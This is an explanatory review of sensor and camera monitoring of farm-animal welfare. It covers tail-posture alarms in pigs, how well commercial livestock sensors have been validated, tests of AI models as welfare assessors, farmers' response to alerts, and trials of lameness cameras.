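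### Lowered tails

Pigs in bare pens sometimes bite each other's tails, and once there is blood, an outbreak can spread quickly. Many farmers cut piglets' tails short, or "dock" them, to prevent this. The EU bans routine docking, but outbreaks are so hard to predict that farmers are reluctant to stop. Pigs tend to tuck or lower their tails before an outbreak becomes obvious, and cameras can measure this change.

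In *Automatic early warning of tail biting in pigs*, D'Eath, Jack and colleagues (2018) hung a 3D camera above the feeder in each pen. The camera measured the distance to each point by timing the return of infrared light pulses. Software found the standing pigs, measured the angle of each tail from 0 degrees (hanging or tucked) to 90 (upright), and calculated the daily percentage of low tails in each pen. The team raised 23 groups of about 29 undocked pigs on slatted floors with little to chew, knowing that this would probably cause biting, and 15 groups had outbreaks.

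In the ten outbreak groups with enough data, low tails rose from 47% of readings two weeks before the outbreak to 56% in the final week. Outbreak groups had more low tails than comparison groups in that final week but not in the week before that, so the warning was about seven days at most. Human observers have found much the same. *Early indicators of tail biting outbreaks in pigs* reports at least seven days' warning, though with large differences between pens. In *Tail posture predicts tail biting outbreaks at pen level in weaner pigs* (Lahrmann, Hansen and colleagues, 2018), the clearest change came late, with 23% of tails hanging on video three days before an outbreak, 25% two days before and 33% on the last day.

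Here, "warning" means warning of an outbreak visible from outside the pen. Staff in the 2018 study also inspected every tail inside the pens. In the final week before an outbreak, 38% of pigs had undamaged tails, versus 66% in the comparison groups. Some of the damage was only redness or flattening, but biting was already well under way when the camera readings rose.

This study doesn't establish a false-alarm rate for outbreaks, because the team didn't turn the readings into an alarm. The reported sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 67% are for detecting tucked tails in single readings. The software also classed a third of the other tails as low, so the measured share of low tails changes less than the true share of tucked tails. If the true share in a pen rose from 20% to 30%, the measured share would rise only from 44% to 50%.

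Each pen averaged over 2,000 readings a day, so a rise of six points would still be measurable. But other things cause rises of that size. Low tails made up 53% of readings in the pens for newly weaned pigs and 63% in the pens they moved to next, a bigger difference than the nine-point rise before an outbreak. Only eight of the 15 outbreak groups showed a statistically clear upward trend beforehand. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the rest would probably go off in many pens where the pigs had just moved.

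Results from ordinary farms add to the doubt about using low tails as an alarm for tail biting. D'Eath, Foister and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in tail posture detected by a 3D machine vision system*, followed 1,692 pigs on seven British farms, some with docked tails. Low tails became less common as pigs grew, by about 0.16 percentage points a day, so an alarm would have to allow for age. They were only about one percentage point more common in periods when tail injuries got worse. Lameness had a larger effect than tail injury, and wounds from fighting were also associated with more low tails. Yet pens with more flank bites had fewer low tails. The team could not explain this, and it doesn't fit the idea that a low tail simply means a pig is faring badly. Severe biting was rare on these farms, and the team visited only about every two weeks, so they may have missed some short outbreaks.

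They concluded that an unusual change in tail posture is a reason to check the pigs, whatever the cause. This is a sensible use of the measure, but a pen-level tail measure can't identify the biter, and removing the biter is an effective way to reduce the damage, according to *Detecting tail biters by monitoring pig screams in weaning pigs*. *Behaviour recognition of tail and ear biting in pigs* (2026) uses software to recognise biting directly on video. The software was about 72% accurate for both tails and ears, but by the time it detects biting, a pig has already been bitten.

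### Following one pig

Software has to track each pig to find the one that is biting others or has stopped eating. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Computer Vision Pipeline for Individual-Level Behavior Analysis*, tested a way to do this on the Edinburgh Pig Behavior Video Dataset, public footage of eight pigs in one pen. A detector first finds the pigs in the first frame. A tracking model then follows each outline, using the pig's recent motion to predict where it will be next. The software cuts each pig out of every frame, converts the pictures to numbers and classifies the sequence as one of nine behaviours.

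The system classified behaviour with 94.2% accuracy, 21 percentage points better than earlier methods. It scored 93.3% for tracking individual pigs, on a measure that penalises both missed pigs and mistaken identities. These results are impressive for animals that look alike and climb over each other, but they come from short clips of a single pen, with 600 labelled frames each, and a person checked the initial detections by eye.

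Identity errors build up over time. If a pig had a 99% chance of keeping the right label through each ten-minute clip, it would have only a 24% chance of keeping it for 24 hours. Once the label is wrong, every later record of how much the pig ate or rested might belong to another pig. *Precision Livestock Farming in Swine Welfare* notes that larger groups make this worse because pigs pile up and lie close together. Yang and colleagues also ran out of computer memory when they tracked four animals for more than 5,000 frames at once, about 14 minutes of their footage, so they processed longer videos in batches.

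Electronic ear tags could correct the labels each time a pig passes a reader, for example at the feeder. D'Eath and colleagues have collected data from farms that use both ear tags and tail cameras, which should show whether a particular pig's tail drops when that pig is hurt. Every animal needs a tag, which is practical for 30 pigs but much less so for 20,000 chickens.

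## How much of this technology has been independently validated?

In 2020, researchers found published tests on new herds for only 14% of the welfare-related sensors on sale for dairy cows and 5% of those for pigs. Several good field tests have followed, but some systems published in 2026 still have not been tested outside the farm that supplied their training data.

A test on new herds is external but not necessarily independent, because the testers may work for the company that sells the system or may have helped build it.

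### Two market counts from 2020

In *A Systematic Review on Commercially Available and Validated Sensor Technologies* (2021), Stygar, Gómez and colleagues counted the sensor products sold for dairy farms. Between March and May 2020 they ran Google searches for terms such as "lameness sensor" and "rumen bolus", read the first 50 results of each, and looked through an online marketplace for farm equipment. They found 129 products from 67 companies, excluding tools used only for breeding. They then searched two scientific databases for tests published since 2000. This gave 1,111 raw search results, including duplicates, from which 42 studies met their requirements, chiefly that the system was tested on a herd that had not been used to develop it. Those studies covered 18 of the 129 products.

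Motion sensors had the largest share of externally tested products, at 11 of 37, compared with one of ten cameras and one of 14 boluses. A product could count as validated even if it performed poorly. Stygar and colleagues called a tool "high performance" only if it passed strict cut-offs, such as sensitivity and specificity above 90%. Sensors often reached that level for lying, standing and rumination, but not for detecting mastitis or scoring body condition.

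The reviewers could not always tell which herds a company had used for development, so they made the lenient assumption that any herd other than the company's own was new to its product. Of the 42 studies, 28 took place on research farms, where staff have more time to keep the equipment clean and working. In a third of the studies, at least one author had helped to develop the technology or represented its maker.

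Gómez and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review on Validated Precision Livestock Farming Technologies for Pig Production*, used nearly the same method for pigs. They found 83 products from 46 companies. Twelve had a published test, and four had an external one. Of the 111 validation studies, eight (7%) were external, and none of those eight tested an ordinary camera, although 45 studies tested cameras. The 7% may be too low, because the reviewers classed 23 studies as internal when the papers left out details such as the sensor's name or the herd's location. Even if all 23 were external, the share would be 28%.

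A product without a published test may still work, and its maker may have private results that show it. Buyers just can't check.

### What later reviews add

Both counts describe the market in 2020. The first included ten dairy cameras, of which seven were thermal, two assessed body condition and one monitored feeding. None assessed lameness, so the 14% figure predates all the field tests of CattleEye. The evidence on collars has grown too. *Wearable Collar Technologies for Dairy Cows* names 13 collars with motion sensors and reports, for example, a 2021 test in which one of them, AfiCollar, agreed well with human observations of eating and rumination.

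Sani and colleagues reviewed research, not products, so their review doesn't update the 14%. They sorted 151 dairy sensor systems, published from 2014 to 2024, by how far each had got from measurement to decision. For 91%, researchers had written an algorithm to interpret sensor data and stopped there. Only 2% combined the result with other information, such as treatment costs, and none recommended or took an action. Fertility is the oldest commercial use of such sensors, but only three articles on the 50 fertility systems tested a model on an outside dataset. For severe mastitis, the review cites a proposed standard of more than 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which few systems approach.

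*Heat Stress Detection in Dairy Cattle Using Intraruminal Bolus Sensors*, a review from August 2026, found no standard way to test these rumen boluses across breeds and climates. It also reports that boluses in commercial barns typically lose 5–15% of their data transmissions, which a short trial beside the receiver could easily miss.

### Why accuracy falls in a new barn

A new barn may have light, floors, camera positions and coat colours that were absent from a camera system's training footage. *Recent Advances in Vision-Based Beef Cattle Body Measurement Technologies*, a review from July 2026, therefore advises developers to separate training and test data by animal, farm, period, breed and sensor.

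Many developers split the data by picture rather than by animal, so the same animal can appear in both the training and test sets. *Evaluating transfer learning strategies for improving dairy cattle body weight prediction* (2026) warns that this overlap inflates accuracy. Datasets on pain and emotion are especially vulnerable because they tend to contain many pictures of few animals. For these datasets, *Going Deeper than Tracking* (2022), a survey of systems that recognize pain and emotion in animals, recommends training on all the animals but one, testing on that one, and repeating this for each animal.

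In *BoviShift*, Shagor, Tonmoy and Miah (2026) measured how much these choices matter. They trained the same type of neural network to estimate weight, height, age, breed and coat colour from photographs of 2,657 beef cattle listed by a marketplace in Bangladesh between 2021 and 2026. When they divided the photographs at random, 899 of the 913 test animals also appeared in the training set. Yet the average weight error was 35 kg, hardly better than the 37 kg for entirely new animals from the same years, and height estimates were slightly better for the new animals. So overlap doesn't always inflate accuracy, though the two tests used different animals and so can't isolate its effect.

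Testing on cattle from a later year made a much bigger difference. When the estimates from each animal's photographs were averaged, the weight error was 34 kg for new animals from the training years. A model trained on 2021–2023 was off by 64 kg for the cattle of 2025, worse than the 61 kg error from always guessing the average training weight. The result varied a lot between training runs, and the best-documented run had an error of only 46 kg. A model trained on data up to 2024 did better on the cattle of 2026, with an error of 39 kg, but became much worse at recognising coat colour. Both the cattle and the way people photographed them changed from year to year, so the study can't show which made the models less accurate. Weight and coat colour aren't welfare measures, but a camera that scores gait or body condition faces the same changes.

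Results from new farms are just as uneven. *Farm-Specific Effects in Predicting Mastitis by Applying Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes models trained on milking-robot and other records from three German farms and tested on a fourth, with the test repeated for each of the four farms. The measure was the chance that a model ranks a random sick cow above a random healthy one, where guessing gives 50%. The models scored 90–96% on one farm, but the best of them reached only 85% on another. A company whose only external test was on the first farm could therefore advertise a score that its model would not reach on some other farms.

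*Comparison of machine learning and validation methods for high-dimensional accelerometer data* (2025) tested models that detect foot lesions from cows' movements. It found little difference in accuracy between testing on farms included in the training data and testing on a farm left out of it, but the predicted risks seemed more reliable on the included farms. If a model gives 100 cows a 30% risk each, about 30 of them should have a lesion. A model can rank cows correctly on a new farm but overstate or understate the risk for all of them, which makes the alert threshold wrong for that farm. For sows, *What's Under the Skin?* (2026) found that a body-condition model trained at one site did poorly on a mixture of animals from two sites.

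Wearables have the same problem with new breeds, and also with longer tests. *Validation of Biosensors for Monitoring Feeding Behaviors in Hanwoo Cattle* (2026) compared two commercial sensors with direct observation of a Korean breed for which nobody had validated them. Most earlier tests had compared readings over an hour or less. Over 24 hours, eating times from a RumiWatch noseband were still positively correlated with observed times, but those from a Nedap neck tag were negatively correlated, so more recorded eating tended to go with less actual eating.

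Accuracy can fall even with the same system and the same animals if a different person judges the animals, because one observer may count a slight limp as lameness and another may not. If all the labels come from a single observer, nobody can tell how much of a model's accuracy comes from detecting lameness and how much from reproducing that observer's particular judgments.

Many researchers acknowledge these problems. *Vision-Based Detection of Estrus-Related Interaction Behavior in Hanwoo Cattle* (2026) used footage from one farm and split it frame by frame, and listed both as limitations. *A Conformer-Based Time–Frequency Decoupling Network for Pig Vocalization Behavior Classification* (2026) kept each pig's calls together, but most of its recordings came from one farm. The label "cross-farm" also needs checking. In *Video-Based Detection of Dairy Cow Hoof-Slipping Behaviour* (2026), the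 second farm had a different floor and different cameras, but the team retrained the part of the model that locates the hooves on footage from that farm. This shows that the method can adapt to a new farm if someone labels new footage, but a farmer who buys a finished product usually won't do that.

### Which parts of welfare have sensors

Pastorelli and colleagues compared 100 sensor studies with 13 welfare indicators that the European Commission has drawn up for its farm-subsidy policy of 2023–2027:

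| Commission indicator | Sensor studies | Main species |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of social behaviour | 27 | Cattle, pigs, poultry, sheep and goats |
| Thermal stress | 20 | Cattle, pigs, poultry |
| Absence of disease | 13 | Cattle, pigs, poultry |
| Locomotion score | 12 | Cattle, pigs |
| Body condition score | 8 | Dairy cattle, goats, poultry |
| Mortality rate | 5 | Poultry, pigs |
| Absence of injuries | 5 | Poultry, cattle |
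| Comfort around resting | 3 | Pigs, cattle, sheep |
| Metabolic health | 3 | Dairy cattle |
| Individual or group housing | 3 | Pigs, poultry, cattle |
| Indoor density | 1 | Pigs |
| Good human–animal relationship | 0 | – |
| Antimicrobial use | 0 | – |

Social behaviour ranks first partly because the category is broad. It includes feeding, drinking, walking and resting, so a study of time spent at the trough counts even if it has little to do with how the animals treat each other. The zero for antimicrobial use is a smaller gap than it looks, since farms and vets already record prescriptions. The zero for the human–animal relationship matters more, because fear of people is a large part of life for many farm animals. An inspector can test for this fear by walking up to a cow and noting when she moves away.

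The table shows what researchers have worked on but not whether they have validated it. Pastorelli and colleagues used a single database, did not grade the quality of the studies, and left out some work on behaviour that lacked physiological measurements. None of the Commission's 13 indicators directly measures what an animal feels, so the review also had no obvious category for a sensor that detects pleasure.

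The two older reviews found the same gap in the market. Gómez and colleagues found no technology that assessed pigs' affective states, good or bad. Stygar and colleagues asked a panel of welfare experts, who saw little potential in validated dairy sensors for assessing whether cows can behave appropriately, though they judged the sensors useful for assessing health and feeding, and motion sensors useful for assessing housing as well. The reviews also found just one motion sensor made for calves and no product designed only for piglets.

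Some of this is changing in research. The programme in the European Federation of Animal Science (EAAP)'s *Book of Abstracts of the 2nd Artificial Intelligence for Animal Science Conference* (2026) includes a talk on measuring dairy calves' play with location sensors and another on how pigs use enrichment material, which gives them something to explore. Play is one of the better candidate signs of positive experience, since sick or hungry calves tend to play less.

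### General-purpose AI models as welfare assessors

A chatbot that can interpret pictures might fill some of these gaps without needing thousands of labelled images for every task. In *AI for One Welfare*, Foris and colleagues (2025) tested this on one of the simplest items in the Welfare Quality protocol, whether a cow is clean or dirty. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the protocol's instructions, told it to act as a welfare scientist with 20 years of experience, and showed it two clean and two dirty examples each of the hind leg, hindquarter and udder. It then judged eight new images of each body part, half of them clean, ten times.

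The model did best when the team removed everything from the image except the body part being assessed. Even then, its accuracy was 0.71 for hind legs, 0.62 for hindquarters and 0.52 for udders, where guessing would give 0.50. It labelled every dirty hind leg and hindquarter correctly, but the published figures imply that it also labelled about 60% of clean hind legs and 75% of clean hindquarters as dirty. Brown coat patches and a tail hanging over the leg may have caused these errors.

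This was a very small demonstration. The 80 answers come from ten runs on only eight pictures, so one unusual leg can change the accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. GPT-4o also dates from 2024 and is several generations behind the models available in late 2026, so its errors are poor evidence of what current models can do.

Tests of newer models have had mixed results. Michigan State University's *Can generative AI detect pain in calves?* describes a trial of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 250 pictures of six calves, taken before and after disbudding (destroying the horn buds with a hot iron). The model and a trained person used the same three-page guide to score 16 facial signs of pain. They agreed well on whether a calf was asleep and moderately on drooping ears and tension above the eyes, but poorly on flared nostrils and backward ears. The person scored backward ears very consistently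 when rating the pictures twice, so the disagreement there probably came from the model's errors. The person was only moderately consistent on tension above the eyes, which limits how well any model could agree. The published results cover agreement on individual signs, but not whether Claude could tell which calves had been disbudded.

*Comparison of model parameters for equine pain face detection* (Jensen, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) tested three of Google's Gemini models on 22 videos of 11 horses, filmed before and after surgery for a dental disease. An expert who didn't know when each video was taken had judged whether the horse showed a pain face. At best, a model agreed with the expert on about 85% of the videos, or roughly 19 of 22. With so few videos, the true figure could be from about 67% to 95%, and picking the best of several settings makes the result look a little better than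 it is. The same model with the same settings also gave different answers on different runs. Videos worked better than still pictures. The models were free versions, not Google's strongest.

General-purpose models can take shortcuts too. Martvel, Zamansky and colleagues found in *Investigating the Capabilities of Large Vision Language Models in Dog Emotion Recognition* that GPT-4o and Gemini often judged a dog's emotion from its surroundings. When the researchers used cropped faces with little background, accuracy fell almost to chance. Such a model might rate a hen on green grass as content and a hen in a bare shed as miserable, regardless of the state of either bird. Those ratings might often be right, but they would measure the housing while appearing to be animal-based scores.

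Newer models will probably make fewer visual mistakes, but they will still need testing against something other than a person's opinion of the same picture. Each update to a model can also change its scores when nothing on the farm has changed.

### What an adequate validation would contain

An adequate test uses the product as farmers receive it. The testers fix the software version and the alert threshold beforehand, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. They don't retrain the system on data from the test farms unless the company retrains it for every customer.

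The test also needs enough farms. If a camera fails on one farm in five, a test on five farms has a 33% chance of missing every failure. With 14 farms, that chance falls to 4%. The test should cover the breeds, floor types and seasons in which the company sells the product, and the testers should publish a result for each farm as well as the average.

How precisely a test measures sensitivity depends more on the number of affected animals than on the total. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, testers need roughly 250 lame cows. If 10% of cows are lame, they have to examine about 2,500, and somewhat more in practice because cows on the same farm tend to resemble each other. Thousands of video frames from 50 cows cannot replace a sample of that size. Shagor and colleagues therefore recommend using one result per animal, training the model several times, and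 testing it on animals from a later year.

For the reference standard, at least two people should score the animals separately, without seeing the system's output, and the study should report how often they agreed. The standard should also include evidence that doesn't depend on their judgement of behaviour, such as foot lesions, laboratory results or the response to a painkiller. The results should also include animals the system couldn't score, because a camera that skips every cow that stops or stumbles may be skipping the lame ones.

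Finally, the testers should have no stake in the outcome. AgrifoodTEF, an EU-funded programme described in EAAP's conference book, already gives companies, especially small ones, access to testing under real farm conditions. It also aims to get their products to market faster, so buyers would need to see the unfavourable results as well as the favourable ones. Because companies update their software and herds change, someone would have to repeat at least part of the test every few years.

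## What do farmers do with the alerts, and do the animals benefit?

Farmers act on a minority of alerts. On four Kentucky dairy farms, someone checked the cow after about one in five alerts for possible illness. When researchers in Colorado had staff use alerts to choose which cows to examine, the cows gave more milk and fewer left the herd than when staff relied on their eyes alone. That result applies to the first weeks after calving. The evidence that lameness cameras benefit cows is much weaker.

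### What farmers notice unaided

A monitor doesn't have to be very accurate to improve on ordinary practice. Farmers recognise only a third of the cows that researchers score as severely lame, according to Dairy Global's *Automatic lameness detection* (2021). Anagnostopoulos and colleagues cite evidence that farmers significantly underestimate how many of their cows are lame. When farmers notice lameness, they tend to treat mainly severe cases, often many weeks after an outside observer would first have called the cow lame.

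Farms usually detect other illnesses by eye too. *Automated health monitoring using sensors*, a 2024 Ag Proud article by Cornell University professor Julio Giordano, reports that about 80% of New York dairy farms choose which cows to examine by looking at them. Some farms do this carefully while the cows are eating, but on many others staff look as the cows walk to or from the milking parlour, when there is less time to notice problems. In the Colorado trial, daily observation led to a diagnosis in 22% of newly calved cows, compared with 37% under a sensor-based programme, although some of the extra cases were probably mild.

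### After the alert

Tuyttens and colleagues cite a finding that only 21% of disease alerts led farmers to check the cow, and credit it to Hogeveen. The figures match those in Eckelkamp and Bewley's *On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology* (2020). In that study, 1,171 cows on four commercial farms wore a leg tag and a collar for a year from October 2015. The software raised an alert when a cow's steps, lying time or eating time fell at least 30% below her own average for the previous ten days. Each farmer received a daily list of alerts and recorded what they thought of each one.

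The system produced 24,012 alerts, or about 16 per farm per day. Farmers believed 55% of them and doubted 8%, so outright distrust was not the main problem. For about a third of all alerts, farmers believed the alert but didn't go to look at the cow. Farms also differed widely, with one checking 2% of its alerts and another 45%.

Some of these decisions were probably sensible. The researchers meant the list to include cows affected by a major change in management as well as sick ones, and a farmer who had just moved a group of cows to another pen would already know why they were behaving differently. Changes in lying time alone caused 41% of the alerts, and farmers were less likely to follow these up than alerts for eating, activity or several changes at once. They also gave more attention to cows that had recently calved, which are at the highest risk of illness. The 21% figure doesn't show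 how many of the unchecked cows were ill.

Other patterns are harder to defend. Farmers were more likely to check a cow on days with 20 or fewer alerts. They were also more likely to check on weekdays than at weekends, although cows can fall ill on any day. As the year went on, they became more likely to ignore alerts completely.

Such alert fatigue is understandable. Pries and colleagues found a predictive value of 39% for mastitis alerts. At that rate, a farmer who checked 20 flagged cows a day would make more than 80 visits a week to cows without visible mastitis. Ignoring the alerts would avoid those visits, but the farmer would also miss about eight cows a day that had mastitis or were about to develop it.

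Tuyttens and colleagues blame low follow-up on information overload and on farmers' feeling that the alerts are inaccurate or not very useful. They add that users rarely understand how these systems work or where they fail. Farmers also generally maintain that their animals' welfare is already adequate, so they have little reason to look for problems they haven't noticed.

### Trials with newly calved cows

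Giordano's group has run two large trials that test whether cows do better when staff use alerts to choose which cows to examine. Both trials used neck tags that measure rumination and activity, and meters that detect a drop in milk yield, but they compared the sensors with different alternatives.

One trial compared sensor alerts with daily examinations. The researchers randomly assigned 625 cows to a full examination every day from the third to the tenth day after calving, and after that whenever a cow gave less milk or looked ill. Staff examined another 624 cows only if they triggered an alert or looked ill. They diagnosed a health disorder in 17% of the cows with daily examinations and 14% of the others.

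*Effect of automating health monitoring on detection of health disorders*, by Perez, Cabrera and Giordano, appears to be an early account of the same trial. It covers the 30 days after calving and has a slightly larger gap, 30.4% against 25.3%. Cows were assigned at random to daily examinations or the alert programme, and the two groups lived together, so they were probably ill about equally often. The alert programme therefore most likely missed some cases, which Giordano thinks were mild infections of the womb or udder.

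The missed cases had no detectable effect on the group's milk yield, on how many cows left the herd within 150 days, or on fertility. A cow with a mild infection may still have felt unwell, but these outcomes wouldn't show it. The alert programme spared many healthy cows an examination. To examine a cow, staff usually lock her head in a feed barrier, which keeps her from resting and eating normally. Perez and colleagues name the New York Farm Viability Institute as the funder.

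The Colorado trial compared alerts with the ordinary practice of looking. In one group, staff examined only the cows that seemed ill during a daily walk through the pen. In the other, they examined only those flagged by the neck tags or milk meters. Bovine Veterinarian's *The Cost of Missing Sick Fresh Cows* gives these results for 1,192 cows in what appears to be the same trial that Giordano describes:

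| Outcome | Visual observation | Automated alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Examined, days 3–21 | 24% | 61% |
| Diagnosed with a disorder | 22% | 37% |
| Treated | 20% | 33% |
| Milk per cow, days 2–21 | 495 kg | 523 kg |
| Sold or dead by day 100 | 17% | 12% |

For every 1,000 cows, the alerts led to 370 more examinations, 150 more diagnoses and 130 more treatments, and 50 fewer cows left the herd. Giordano's article gives a smaller increase in examinations, about 50%. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true reduction in cows leaving the herd could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 90 per 1,000.

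It is less clear why the cows did better. Bovine Veterinarian reports that the researchers suggest visual observation missed sick cows, which then went untreated and gave less milk. If so, cows without a diagnosis should have given less milk in the visual group, because more of them had undetected illness. Giordano's article reports that they gave the same amount. That result fits better with faster treatment of the cows that staff did find. Under the farm's procedures, cows that looked ill waited until the following day for an examination, a delay that a farm could remove without buying sensors. The milk meters may also have contributed, since the visual group's staff did not use them to choose cows.

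More milk and fewer cows leaving the herd are encouraging but indirect signs of welfare. Farmers sell cows for many reasons, and a cow that stays in the herd isn't necessarily comfortable. More cows in the alert group also spent time in the hospital pen. The results would be more informative if they included how many days each cow had a fever, refused food or showed signs of pain. Merck sells the neck tags, and neither article names a funder for the Colorado trial.

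Both trials show what alerts can achieve when staff routinely respond to them. A farm that checked only 21% of alerts would presumably benefit less, though not necessarily only one-fifth as much, because the Kentucky farmers prioritized the recently calved cows that the Cornell group studied. The results also don't apply to pigs or chickens, because an alarm for a whole pen or flock doesn't identify which animals to examine.

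### Do lameness cameras reduce lameness?

Farms are adopting cameras faster than evidence of their benefit is accumulating. The CattleEye camera system is now going into all 46 farms that supply milk to the British retailer M&S, according to FarmingUK's *AI welfare cameras rolled out across 46 M&S dairy farms* (2026).

FarmingUK reports that, in a University of Liverpool trial on one large British farm, the share of cows that became severely lame was four times lower among those monitored by CattleEye than in the comparison group. Cows that the system observed consistently also had 2.5 times fewer moderate and chronic cases.

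There appears to be no published paper on this trial. In their 2025 paper, the Liverpool group (Siachos and colleagues) tested how well the system detects lameness, not whether using it reduces lameness. FarmingUK's article doesn't give the number of cows, the trial's length, the method of assigning cows to groups or the funder. It quotes only CattleEye's UK business development manager.

Without those details, "four times lower" could mean a fall from 40% to 10%, or from eight cows to two. If the camera scored lameness in one group and people scored it in the other, the difference could also partly reflect the two methods. The "consistently observed" cows may have been healthier already, since a cow in a hospital pen may not walk under the camera at all.

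Cramer and colleagues, three of whom worked for CattleEye, published a small controlled trial with a clearer design. In a herd of 2,300 cows, they looked for animals whose camera scores had been rising for 14 days but had recently been in the sound range. Odd-numbered cows went on the hoof trimmers' list for the following week and even-numbered cows didn't. Over the next 56 days, the researchers counted how often each cow's score exceeded her highest score before the trial.

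This happened on 11% of days for the 64 cows on the trimming list and 13% for the other 68, a difference of about one day in 56. Among cows in their first lactation, the estimated benefit was 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a benefit of 25.5 points to a harm of 5. Among the quarter of cows with the lowest scores beforehand, the estimated benefit was 18.8 points, and the interval just reached zero.

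Cramer and colleagues conclude that early trimming improved mobility in those two subgroups. The data support this tentatively at best, because the researchers divided the herd in several ways, and each additional subgroup makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. The camera also measured the outcome, and nobody scored the cows independently. Trimming could change how a cow's back looks from above without making her more comfortable.

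Individual farms have reported better results, but these are weaker evidence. On a Welsh farm with 300 Holsteins, the share of cows with mobility problems fell from 25.4% to 13.5% in the six months after it installed CattleEye (Business Wales, 2021). The same person did all the scoring, which makes the two figures comparable, but the farm had no control group and its foot trimmer began to visit twice as often. Business Wales' *Moreton Farm Project Update* (2025) describes a farm that installed the camera, increased trimming visits to once a fortnight and then weekly at busy times, and trained staff to treat cows between visits. If lameness falls there, the camera may have contributed little. But extra trimming could also be how a camera helps, by showing a farmer how much work there is to do. A trial could separate these effects by giving two groups of farms the same extra trimming but only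 one group the camera.

### From an alert to relief

A farm can have an accurate detector but too little capacity to treat the cows it flags. In Cramer and colleagues' trial, the hoof trimmers had room for only five to 12 of the newly flagged cows each week. Once those slots are full, a more sensitive camera only lengthens the waiting list, unless it also helps the farmer decide which cows to treat first.

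If a camera flags 53 of 100 cows with severe foot lesions, the rate that Siachos and colleagues found, and staff follow up 21% of those alerts, as in Kentucky, they would look at about 11 of the 100 cows. Repeated alerts for the same cow would raise that number, and alert fatigue would lower it. Doubling the follow-up rate would help as many cows as doubling the camera's sensitivity, but sensitivity can't double from 53% because it can't exceed 100%.

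Treatment may also come late. Farmers Weekly reports that CattleEye uploads the video after milking and produces its report the next day, partly because many farms have poor internet connections. That delay matters little if a hoof trimmer comes that week, but a cow flagged just after a monthly visit could wait four weeks for treatment.

Prompt treatment seems to help lame cows. In one controlled trial, researchers scored cows by eye every fortnight and treated the lame ones in one group, leaving the other group to the farmers' usual care. Two weeks later, 78% of the promptly treated cows were sound, compared with 66% of the others. Across the whole study, 81% of the treated group's scores were sound, compared with 66% of the other group's. Most of the lesions were bruised soles or digital dermatitis, and fewer than 7% were severe. A camera could plausibly provide the same benefit with less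 labour, but only if it detects such mild cases, and the cameras tested so far miss most of them.

The treatment also has to work. Thomas, Miguel-Pacheco and colleagues, in *Evaluation of treatments for claw horn lesions in dairy cows*, pointed out that thousands of cows are treated for these lesions every year, yet there was little experimental evidence on which treatments work best. A farm that detects lameness earlier but then trims the foot badly may not help the cow and may even harm her.

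### When people stop looking

Monitoring could make some animals worse off if staff trust it too much, because a cow without an alert may get less attention than she would on a farm with no sensors. In the Cornell trial that compared alerts with daily examinations, Giordano reports that about 15–20% of cows never triggered an alert and that staff identified them by looking. He kept visual checks in the alert group because an earlier study showed that the neck tags missed some sick cows.

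The gaps are larger for illnesses that a sensor wasn't designed to detect. In Pfrombeck and colleagues (2025), a rumen bolus flagged 25% of cases of metritis, an infection of the womb, and two of 42 cases of leg and foot disease (5%). If farmers notice a third of lame cows unaided, adding this bolus would raise the total to about 36%, assuming that the bolus and the farmer miss cows independently. If farmers relied on the bolus and stopped looking, detection would fall to 5%. Installing it could therefore slightly improve the care of lame cows or make it far worse, depending on whether farmers keep checking for lameness themselves.

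There is little evidence that farmers rely too much on sensors. Tuyttens and colleagues offer one possible example from outside welfare, a survey in which 15% of dairy farmers used only sensors to decide when to inseminate their cows. The Kentucky farmers relied on their sensors too little. Some developers also present their products as an aid to the people who inspect animals. *Cattle health cameras being developed to support pen riders, not replace them* (Burton, 2026) describes cameras under development at two Queensland feedlots to help pen riders, the staff who ride through the pens looking for sick cattle. Feedlots that buy the cameras may still decide to keep fewer riders.

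Tuyttens and colleagues worry that farmers under economic pressure are more likely to use the time that sensors save to keep more animals or employ fewer people than to spend it with the animals. They also expect machines to take over neutral or pleasant contact, such as feeding and observing, and leave people with vaccinations and painful procedures. Animals might then learn to associate people mainly with pain, which would make later handling more frightening.

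This prediction is reasonable, but Giordano's results point to an exception. In that study, sensors replaced an unpleasant form of contact, since fewer cows had to stand in headlocks for an examination they didn't need. The effect on animals probably depends on which task a sensor replaces. A simple test would be to compare how close cows let a stranger come before and after a farm installs sensors.

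The slowest change would be a loss of stockpeople's skill. They learn to notice a dull eye or a cow standing slightly apart by looking at thousands of healthy and sick animals, and those who visit only flagged cows get less practice with the rest. Tuyttens and colleagues argue that this could leave nobody able to spot problems when the system fails. They cite Danish research that identified technology breakdowns as a risk factor for animal neglect on pig and cattle farms. That research shows that such failures can have serious consequences, but not that staff had lost their skills.

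They also give a reason to doubt the more pessimistic version of this argument. How much a person cares about animals seems to be a fairly stable trait, so using a tablet computer may not make an attentive stockperson indifferent. The workforce could still change if farms start hiring people for their technical skills. Researchers could test whether skill declines by asking staff on farms with and without long-established monitors to pick out sick animals by eye, with the screens off.

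## Which welfare problems does it pay a farm to detect?

Detecting a welfare problem pays best when the problem kills animals, spreads between them or sharply cuts what they produce. Detecting milder problems pays less reliably, even when they cause more suffering in total, and detecting problems that come from an animal's breed or housing may not pay at all. A farm with an accurate detector can therefore still save money by leaving some sick or lame animals untreated.

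### Where welfare and profit agree

It most clearly pays a farm to detect deaths and contagious diseases. If a pig dies before slaughter, the farm loses the money it spent on feed, and a contagious infection in one pig can lead to the loss of many more. In *The dangers of AI farming*, the philosophers Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch contrast an outbreak of avian flu, which could be extremely costly, with lameness in a single chicken, which costs little.

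Sick animals also eat less. Berckmans describes a test of a cough monitor in which the farmer could not see the alerts. The farmer took ten days to start treating one infection, treated a second five days after the monitor detected it, and never noticed a third. Feed intake fell markedly each time, so earlier treatment could have helped the pigs and the farm's income. Three infections are too few to show how much time a monitor usually saves.

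In *Economic feasibility of using sensing technologies for welfare monitoring*, Stygar, Pastell and colleagues simulated the return on sensors for tail biting, respiratory disease and pen fouling (pigs soiling the area where they should lie). They varied the starting probability of each problem from 10% to 50% and assumed that a sensor reduced its spread by 0% to 80%. Sensors could pay for themselves, especially against problems that spread fast. But the team found only three earlier economic studies of such technology in pigs and very little information on its accuracy, so nobody knows which of the assumed reductions is realistic. They also call the investment questionable on farms with persistent welfare problems.

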